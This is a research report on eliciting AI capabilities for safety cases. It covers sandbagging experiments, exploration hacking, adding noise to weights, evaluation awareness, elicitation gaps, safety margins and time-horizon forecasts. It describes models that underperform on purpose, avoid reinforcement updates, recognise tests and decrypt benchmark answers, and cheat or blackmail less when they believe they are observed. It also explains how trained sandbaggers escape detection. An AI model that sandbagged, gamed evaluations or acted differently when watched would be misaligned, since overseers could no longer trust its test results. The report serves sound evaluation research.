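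A developer can try to detect sandbagging, or remove it by training the model to perform at its best, whether or not it was holding back. Detection is harder in one respect, because the method has to catch sandbagging models without flagging models that aren't sandbagging. Removal only has to ensure that no model ends up underperforming, so it does no harm if a model that wasn't sandbagging also improves.

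An argument that a model cannot cause serious harm depends more on removing deliberate underperformance than on detecting it. But if a model still scores low after training meant to remove it, testers can't tell whether the model had no hidden ability or the training failed to bring it out. Detection would help settle that. A developer that found a model hiding its abilities would also have reason to worry about much more than one test score.

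### An auditing game

Researchers at AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried both approaches in December 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers that did better when the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead investigators.

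The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model:

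| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. Coin tosses would average two and a half. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably exaggerate what the team believed, but the errors were serious. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

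Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to make the mistakes a weaker model makes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Yew was a copy of a weak model that the blue team already knew to be benign, padded to look larger. The blue team expected better performance from a model that size and took its ordinary mistakes as evidence of sandbagging. An automated tool for analysing transcripts made a similar error with Baobab when it flagged a score of almost exactly 50% as deliberate.

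Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried 16 system prompts, some of them irrelevant, including Bible verses, on the theory that these would help only a model that was holding back. Many of them raised the benign models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Probes did better, and their scores were clearly elevated for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* notes that such probes vary from model to model and have difficulty recognising different types of deception.

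Training gave much clearer results. For each test, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model, one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. Cedar then always scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, so one demonstration per test would have restored both sandbaggers' performance.

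The same method was less reliable for detecting sandbagging. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed Baobab was a sandbagger. Oak's gain was also misleading. Its password unlocked only 13 points, so the other 22 or so must have come from something else, such as ordinary under-elicitation or learning from the example. A large rise after training doesn't measure how much a model was hiding.

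The demonstration also had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Testers without a hacking demonstration would have concluded that Oak was a poor hacker. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked others, but Oak shows that this can fail when a model hides only one skill.

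Training away refusals, as developers do to make a helpful-only model, didn't recover either sandbagger's hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, but they often used examples much closer to the tests. A developer that only prompted a helpful-only model would probably have missed what Cedar could do. The researchers recommend that, for now, developers train on examples of the task they are testing, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

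### When the available teachers are weaker than the model

The blue team had a stronger model to write its demonstrations. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use, and human experts may not be able to write good demonstrations for open-ended work such as research. If they can't, the developer must train the model with help from less capable people or models, which researchers call weak supervision.

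*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) compared SFT alone, RL alone and SFT followed by RL under weak supervisors. The training failed when a model could tell training from deployment. Such a model can perform well during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then underperform again afterwards.

How much this weakens an inability argument depends on what the developer trains the model to do. If the training tasks include the dangerous ability itself, a model that does its best to avoid being changed shows testers that ability. This tactic is more useful to a model when the training uses stand-in tasks, or when the supervisors can't recognise good work. It is also a serious problem for developers who want honest effort from a model on tasks such as safety research, where the result matters more than the score.

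Training on a weaker model's answers can recover a hidden ability when testers can check those answers. In one experiment in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), a model with 14 billion weights hid its coding ability. The researchers trained it on answers from a model with only 4 billion weights, after discarding the poor ones, and it recovered its full ability in about 80 to 100 training steps. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models often stayed far below their real ability after training on Llama 7B's mediocre answers. Filtering may explain the difference. Testers can check code by running it, but checking a plan to deceive an employee is much harder.

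### Exploration hacking

RL seems the natural choice when a model outgrows its teachers, but it depends on the model trying different things. Jang and colleagues used a common form of RL in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group average:

advantage = (score − group average) / spread of the group's scores

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one succeeds, scoring 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of -0.125. The training shifts the model towards whatever it did in the successful attempt. If all eight attempts fail and score 0, each has an advantage of 0, and the training doesn't change the model.

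In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying the actions that RL would reinforce, so its score stays flat during training, as an incapable model's would. Developers that use RL to find the worst a model could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would take the flat score as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Jang and colleagues made versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B that underperformed on purpose, then tried to recover their abilities with reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one version picked wrong answers at random. Its accuracy soon rose from 25% to over 50%, because its attempts varied enough for some to be right. Another version, which chose answers by a fixed rule unrelated to the question, didn't improve at all, even though it followed the rule only about 80% of the time.

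Other versions underperformed only when a cue suggested that they were in a safety evaluation. One of them passed about 65% of test cases in a set of coding tasks without the cue and about 20% with it. RL did not raise its score with the cue, although a more weakly trained version of the same model improved to two or three times its starting score. In a biology test with a search tool, another model got better at answering questions when the cue was absent and worse when it was present. Jang and colleagues instructed a model, without special training, to underperform on a benchmark for writing efficient code for graphics chips. It recovered within 100 training steps, while a model specially trained to underperform was still far below its ability after 500.

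The resistance had other weaknesses. SFT on good examples supplies the right behaviour directly, so the model doesn't have to find it itself. In the biology test, ten steps of SFT raised accuracy from 80% to 98%, as high as a control model reached through RL. A monitor that saw only the models' final answers could also tell them from smaller models that were genuinely incapable. Tasks with partial credit were harder to resist, since a bad program may still pass some tests and RL can reinforce the attempts that score higher. Testers can therefore make RL more robust by scoring attempts in small increments.

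The researchers tested only mid-sized models from one family and tried only one RL algorithm. Their good examples showed exactly the behaviour they wanted to recover, and testers looking for a real dangerous ability may not have such examples.

Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in leading commercial models, without training them to do it. When told in the prompt only that they were in RL training, the models rarely reasoned about avoiding updates. When they were also encouraged to think strategically and given a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the underperformance across models was ordinary sandbagging, such as giving wrong answers to avoid sharing harmful information.

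In a second experiment, 12 models could find the same information by reading files. Another model, acting as judge, classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained all of the information and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about this strategy but don't pursue it spontaneously, since many that thought about it did not then underperform. The 17.9% rate makes that conclusion less reassuring, because real training environments may contain documents about the training, and few developers check every file for clues.

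### Adding noise to the weights

A 2024 method from Tice and colleagues seemed to both detect and remove sandbagging without examples of the dangerous task. They added random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower the performance of a model that isn't sandbagging, but in a sandbagging model it might disrupt the underperformance first. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score with no noise and called the result the improvement ratio.

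The ratio was at most 1.14 for honest models, averaged over repeated runs, and at least 1.18 for sandbaggers. The highest, about 10, came from a model told to answer grade-school science questions wrongly. Its starting score must have been below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test with four or five options. A model can hardly score that low without knowing many of the answers, so a score well below chance is itself a sign of sandbagging. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

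Later tests were less encouraging. The researchers who ran the auditing game went on to try a version of the method on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they weren't, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. Noise also raised sandbaggers' scores after a password had turned off the sandbagging, so some of the rise came from correcting ordinary under-elicitation. Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise temporarily raised their coding model's scores when it was underperforming and only lowered them when it wasn't. The method seems to work on some sandbaggers, but testers can't yet tell in advance which ones.

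Other researchers are trying to find the mechanism behind sandbagging inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes interventions that bring out hidden abilities, but they require access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already use SFT. The paper also warns that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to make sandbagging harder to remove.

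### Models that recognise a test

To hide an ability only during testing, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This awareness can also raise scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model, while taking a test of finding obscure information on the web, sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers, which would make a model look more capable than it is.

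Evaluation awareness can also make a model look safer than it is. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with ideas like "fake" and "fictional." The model had never resorted to blackmail in a particular simulated scenario, but it sometimes did with the patterns suppressed. The experiment measured conduct, not ability, but a model that behaves better because it suspects a test could also perform worse for the same reason.

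Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked it to something the model did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits combined readings of the models' internal activity with a judge's score. cheema objects that the 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Different measures can also disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that this model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while another of Anthropic's measures suggested the opposite.

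In an informal experiment from November 2026, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that sentence added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer testing Fable 5.2 would get quite different results depending on whether the test looked like a test.

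In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. More evaluation awareness would make it more likely that Anthropic has underestimated the capabilities, because a model that recognises a test of covert ability can fail it on purpose.

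According to Kumari, Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company. It also acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it intends to keep other arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this supplements an inability argument with a control argument.

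Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic reasoned that a sandbagging model might not always mention that it was holding back, but would probably mention it sometimes. If the model admitted it in only 1% of transcripts, the chance that 1,000 independent transcripts would contain no admission would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. So the check is very likely to catch a model that occasionally admits to sandbagging, as long as the grader recognises the admission. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that the check could fail exactly when the danger becomes serious. Cedar shows one way this could happen, because it held back without writing anything that revealed this.

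### How far engineered sandbaggers resemble real ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to have a flaw. A model that began sandbagging without such training might behave differently, which could make its sandbagging harder or easier to deal with.

Real sandbagging could be harder to remove than sandbagging that researchers train into a model. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning only slightly changes a model's existing mechanisms, so a habit that researchers add at the end of training may be as easy to remove as it was to add. Sandbagging that develops over a long training run could be spread more deeply through the weights. A real sandbagger might also notice attempts at elicitation and adapt to them, which Cedar and Oak could not do.

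Model organisms whose hidden abilities can be elicited with a few prompts are weak evidence about more capable models. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, therefore built one that withstands more kinds of elicitation than earlier ones while keeping its hidden ability. Detectors also need demanding tests, and *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines how well they work on models adapted to evade them.

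Real sandbagging could also be easier to detect. Cedar and Oak had their policy built in, so they didn't have to think about it. A model without one would have to work out whether it was being tested, which abilities to hide and how badly to perform, and today's models do much of their difficult thinking in writing. Jang and colleagues' models reasoned openly about underperforming, and monitors caught them. In a practice round of the auditing game, the blue team found obvious deliberate mistakes in a model trained on examples of instructed underperformance. Detection would lose this advantage if models stopped writing out their reasoning, or if a dishonest developer built the policy in, the case the auditing game represents best.

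The objection therefore weakens the evidence that sandbagging can be removed more than the evidence that it can escape detection. Cedar shows that a model can hide an ability without visible signs, and this would be true even if most real sandbaggers were clumsier. The success of a single demonstration shows only that the method worked on two models made from the same base model. An inability argument that depends on removal needs the method to work on a model that nobody designed to sandbag, and no experiment has shown that it does.

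Mistral Large is the closest thing to a natural case, since Tice and colleagues had not trained it to underperform. They told it to do its best on school mathematics problems, but it also read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It did worse than when the note said that a poor result would prevent deployment, and adding noise to its weights restored its full performance. This result is encouraging, but the experiment covered one model and one test, and the researchers made sure that the model read the note.

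## Measuring the elicitation gap and setting a safety margin

Testers usually have to assume that they missed some of a model's capability, so a developer making an inability argument needs to know how much. If better elicitation could raise the model's score by a few points, the developer could allow for that and still argue that the model is safe, but if it could raise the score tenfold, the argument would work only for very weak models.

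### Why nobody can observe the whole gap

For one set of weights and one test, the elicitation gap is:

gap = best obtainable score − measured score

The best obtainable score is the highest that anyone could reach from the model's weights with any prompt, scaffold, budget or fine-tuning run they could afford. The elicitation gap therefore depends on who is trying, and is smaller for a customer who can only send prompts than for a thief who has the weights and the money to fine-tune them.

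Testers can observe the measured score but not the best obtainable score, which depends on every possible method, including those nobody has invented. The highest score so far is only a lower bound on the best obtainable score, so published gaps are probably underestimates, except where luck has inflated them.

One way researchers estimate the elicitation gap is to retest an old model with newer methods. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The scores range from 33.6% with one scaffold to 53.6% with another. Anthropic released two versions of that model in 2024, so if the scores mix them, some of the 20-point difference comes from the different weights, not the scaffolds.

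Independent teams can also work on the same model. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed scaffolds on one model. The best scaffold solved 147 software issues and the five together solved 184, so the model could solve at least 37 issues that its best scaffold missed. The five had only 52 solved issues in common. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked could run all five scaffolds and solve all 184. Some of the extra 37 may be due to repetition, since five attempts with a single scaffold would probably also solve more issues than one attempt.

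Finally, researchers can hide an ability on purpose, as in password-locked models, so they know what score an elicitation method should recover. That score can still be too low, because in the auditing game, training Cedar on one demonstration raised its scores above those it reached with its password.

### Three units for the gap

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but the measured gap then depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the tasks are all far too easy or far too hard, even a large improvement in elicitation barely changes the score. The gap also has a ceiling, since a model that scores 62.7% cannot show a gap of more than 37.3 points.

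Measuring the gap as a multiple of the time horizon avoids that ceiling. For example, AISI's larger token budget lengthened the leading models' time horizon on its cyber tasks sevenfold, or nearly three doublings. Measured horizons are still only lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR treats its own time horizons that way, although it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models.

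The third unit is training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by training a bigger model. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it as follows:

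1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One team trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 answers to a mathematical word problem. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion weights beat a model with 175 billion weights that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The verifier was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Where no such comparison exists, researchers can estimate the gain from how scores rise with training compute. If 200 times more compute raises a score by 20 points, an enhancement that raises it by 8 points is equivalent to about 8 times more compute (200^(8/20)).

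Davidson and colleagues did this for a range of published techniques:

| Enhancement | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
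| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | more than 10x on a coding benchmark | none | about 80x |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26x on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |

Most of the enhancements improved performance as much as using more than 5x the training compute would, and many as much as using more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000, which many people who could never train such a model could afford.

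The numbers are rough, because the researchers ran no experiments and relied on results that other teams had published, often to promote a new technique. A 20x gain on arithmetic from a calculator doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. A gain can also be large only because extra training compute does little for that benchmark. The unit has no meaning for tasks that no model can attempt without a scaffold, which include most agent tasks and many of the tasks that matter most for inability arguments.

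### METR's early measurement

METR (2024) was among the first to measure the gap directly for agents. It gave 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server or fixing a broken one, to a series of agents built on GPT-4. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their performance had levelled off.

GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time in the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a separate model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the full scaffold made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training had.

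METR concluded that testers should not rely on a raw model, and tentatively that a model with competent post-training is hard to improve dramatically. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless setup can also lower a score. METR said its estimates might be too high because it had picked tasks of middling difficulty, which exaggerates the differences between agents, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They might be too low because few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, which OpenAI had probably optimised less, and because METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service.

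### Whether the gap is shrinking

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap from scaffolds seems to have shrunk. For Claude Opus 4.5, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives 76.8% with a minimal scaffold, 77.6% with a fuller one and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. The range is about 4 points, compared with 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A higher score leaves less room to improve, so the share of failures that a better setup removes is a fairer measure. That share fell from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, suggests that added scaffold complexity brings diminishing returns, but presents this as an intuition that still needs testing.

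Other results from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, show large gaps. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a test with last year's budget underestimates a current model's abilities more than it did an older model's.

These findings are compatible. Developers probably train their models heavily on ordinary coding with ordinary tools, so a plain scaffold gets most of what the model can do on a coding benchmark. Performance on tasks that require a long memory or a large budget still depends on a setup that many testers don't use, and a complete cyberattack is more like those tasks than like a single software fix. But nobody seems to have measured the gap with one fixed procedure across several generations of models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that earlier controlled comparisons of scaffolds concentrated on coding. We therefore don't know whether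 the gap is growing or shrinking overall, and a developer can't assume that the gap it measured on its last model will be a large enough margin for the next.

### What academic papers test when they report that AI cannot do something

A reviewer may also look to published research for evidence that models can't do a task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examines how far such research lags behind the best models. Its search found 112,303 candidate papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and a language model picked out 18,574 that tested named models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

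The study compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about three-quarters of that distance. The lag grew by about 4 points a year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model was GPT-3.5 or older.

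The estimated lag depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse, only 18% gave test dates, so they assumed that the rest ran their tests 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model that has an index score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but the headline number may be about three times too large.

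The setups are harder to judge, because most papers don't describe them fully. Of the full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Yet about 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor or civil servant can therefore be told that AI fails at diagnosis when the paper tested only a small, cheap model without reasoning or tools.

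Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many such conclusions are wrong. Papers with negative findings were no further behind than papers with positive ones, so the audit found no evidence that old models explain the negative results. The narrower lesson for inability arguments is that a published failure is evidence about one model in one setup, and a reviewer who can't find out the setup shouldn't count it as evidence about a newer model.

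### Whether two enhancements multiply

Developers often want to convert the gap into time, so that they can compare it with the pace of progress. Suppose that testers missed two enhancements, one worth 5x training compute and one worth 3x. If the gains multiply, the model is as capable as one trained with 15x the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that equals:

ln 15 / ln 5 ≈ 1.7 years of progress

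The growth rate should include better algorithms as well as more chips. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms in a year, which is a 9x increase in "effective" compute. At that rate, a 15x increase would take only about 1.2 years.

Whether the gains multiply is the weaker assumption. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains usually fall well short of the product, but had too little data to test this. Their estimates for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers, do show that an enhancement has no fixed value to multiply by. They estimated the gain from fine-tuning alone, and again when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer:

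| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and voting | What voting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5x | 6x | 1.2x |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 5x | 12x | 2.4x |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67x | 2,400x | 36x |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,700x | 1,200,000x | about 700x |

Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausibly high, and the largest suggest that the method is unreliable on hard mathematics. Even on the two easier benchmarks, the estimated gain from the same voting technique was twice as large on one as on the other. The developers of AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, added six enhancements one after another. The success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly after three of the additions.

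Testers can check whether the gains from two enhancements multiply by running a model with neither enhancement, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose that a fivefold increase in compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, so a threefold increase adds about 7. A model scores 40% with neither enhancement, 50% with the first and 47% with the second, so the first matches a fivefold increase in compute and the second a threefold increase. If these gains multiply, the model should score about 57% with both. If it scores 52%, the enhancements mostly fix the same failures, and together they are worth about 1.2 years of compute growth instead of 1.7.

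The combined gain can also exceed the product of the individual gains. For example, a tool may be useless until a scaffold gives the model enough memory to use it, so each change helps little alone but the two together help a lot. Multiplying the gains is therefore a sensible way to set a margin unless an experiment shows that they overlap, because an overestimate leads to some unneeded caution, while an underestimate could lead the developer to treat a dangerous model as safe.

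### Setting the margin

A safety margin has to cover the elicitation gap and any progress before the next test. In terms of compute, the calculation is:

required distance from the threshold = elicitation allowance × growth before the next test

With an allowance of 15x and a new test after every fourfold increase in compute, the developer needs evidence that the model is at least 60x (15 × 4) away from the threshold. A model 100x away meets this requirement, but one 40x away needs stronger safeguards now, even though it fails today's capability tests.

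Nobody can measure that distance precisely, because companies describe their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Developers have therefore tended to build the margin into the tests. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it met the evaluation threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A low pass mark helps, but it can't replace good elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump on the buffer overflow test showed.

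The companies also set rules for when to test again. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the policy's October 2024 revision, quotes the 2023 rule, which required a test after every 4x increase in effective compute and every three months to monitor fine-tuning. The revised policy called for a full assessment after six months or more than a 4x increase, and Anthropic would "routinely" check whether one was due. The post considers this weaker. At 9x growth a year, effective compute takes nearly eight months to grow 4x, so the time limit would usually have triggered a test first under either version. Doubling the interval therefore mattered more than keeping the 4x threshold.

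An Anthropic employee replied in a comment on the post that the company's tests had involved significant under-elicitation, but that its models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to be low. This argument relies on a safety margin, and it gets weaker with each generation of models unless elicitation improves.

Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The 2025 version relied on an "alert threshold", a test result meant to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The company could test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made its "safety buffer" too small.

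The fixed multiples no longer play a central part in either policy. Under its April 2026 framework, Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests later versions if they become materially more capable in ways that could undermine the case for their safety. The framework keeps the alert thresholds and the buffer but does not specify how large the buffer should be. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure raise the threshold each time a model reaches it.

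Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, which calls for conservative tests. It treats AI research differently because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google itself at using its models for that purpose. For this capability, it may also rely on how much the models speed up its own work. This is a good way to reduce the gap, because the best available users are already trying to get as much as they can from the model. It doesn't work for building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, which a company has no reason to do in its everyday work.

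Anthropic's July 2026 policy is organised around published arguments about risk instead of fixed safety levels. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For AI systems that might sabotage their developer, the threshold applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic expects the first safety arguments may rely heavily on the limits of what the systems can do. Setting the threshold at plausible sabotage serves as a safety margin, but two reviewers could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

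The old multiples were easier to check, but little evidence supported them, since a 4x interval is smaller than the gain from most of the single enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied. A margin based on evidence would start with the largest gap anyone has found on a comparable model and task, then add room for growth until the next test. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer may need a smaller margin if it can monitor how customers use its model and withdraw dangerous enhancements. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so it needs the largest margin.

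## Forecasting when a capability threshold will be crossed

A safety margin keeps a model below a threshold, but how long the margin lasts depends on how fast capabilities grow. An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date, after which the developer has to test again or stop relying on the argument.

An argument that a model cannot cause serious harm can stop holding because the developer replaces the model with a better one, or because people get more out of the old model with better scaffolds and larger budgets. Most published trends follow the best model available at each date, so they are better for predicting when a developer's next model will cross a threshold than how long an existing model will stay below it.

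### From a growth rate to a date

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the forecast is:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Suppose a developer measures a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and has set its threshold at 40 hours, an invented figure. Since 40 is 3.33 times 12, about 1.74 doublings remain:

| Assumption | Time to threshold |
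|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 4 months | about 7 months |
| It doubles every 89 days | about 5 months |
| It doubles every 196 days | about 11 months |
| It doubles every 4 months, but the true horizon is already 24 hours | about 3 months |

The last row shows how the elicitation gap changes the forecast. If testers elicited only half of the model's true horizon, the threshold is one doubling time closer than they think, no matter how far away it is.

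### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, which describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

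Such a curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 10% chance on a 108-hour task. An attacker who can try ten times may care more about the 10% horizon. Using that horizon moves the forecast crossing more than three doublings earlier, or about a year if the horizon doubles every 4 months. Extra tries don't help with every task, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

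METR's original data, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Five of them show the growth:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
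| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and on which tasks METR uses:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. At a 4-month doubling time, that revision would bring a threshold date forward by two and a half months. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so the January figures have since been revised.

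*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some or all of the people had failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short. By the formula, an error of that size moves the forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at a 4-month doubling time.

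### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

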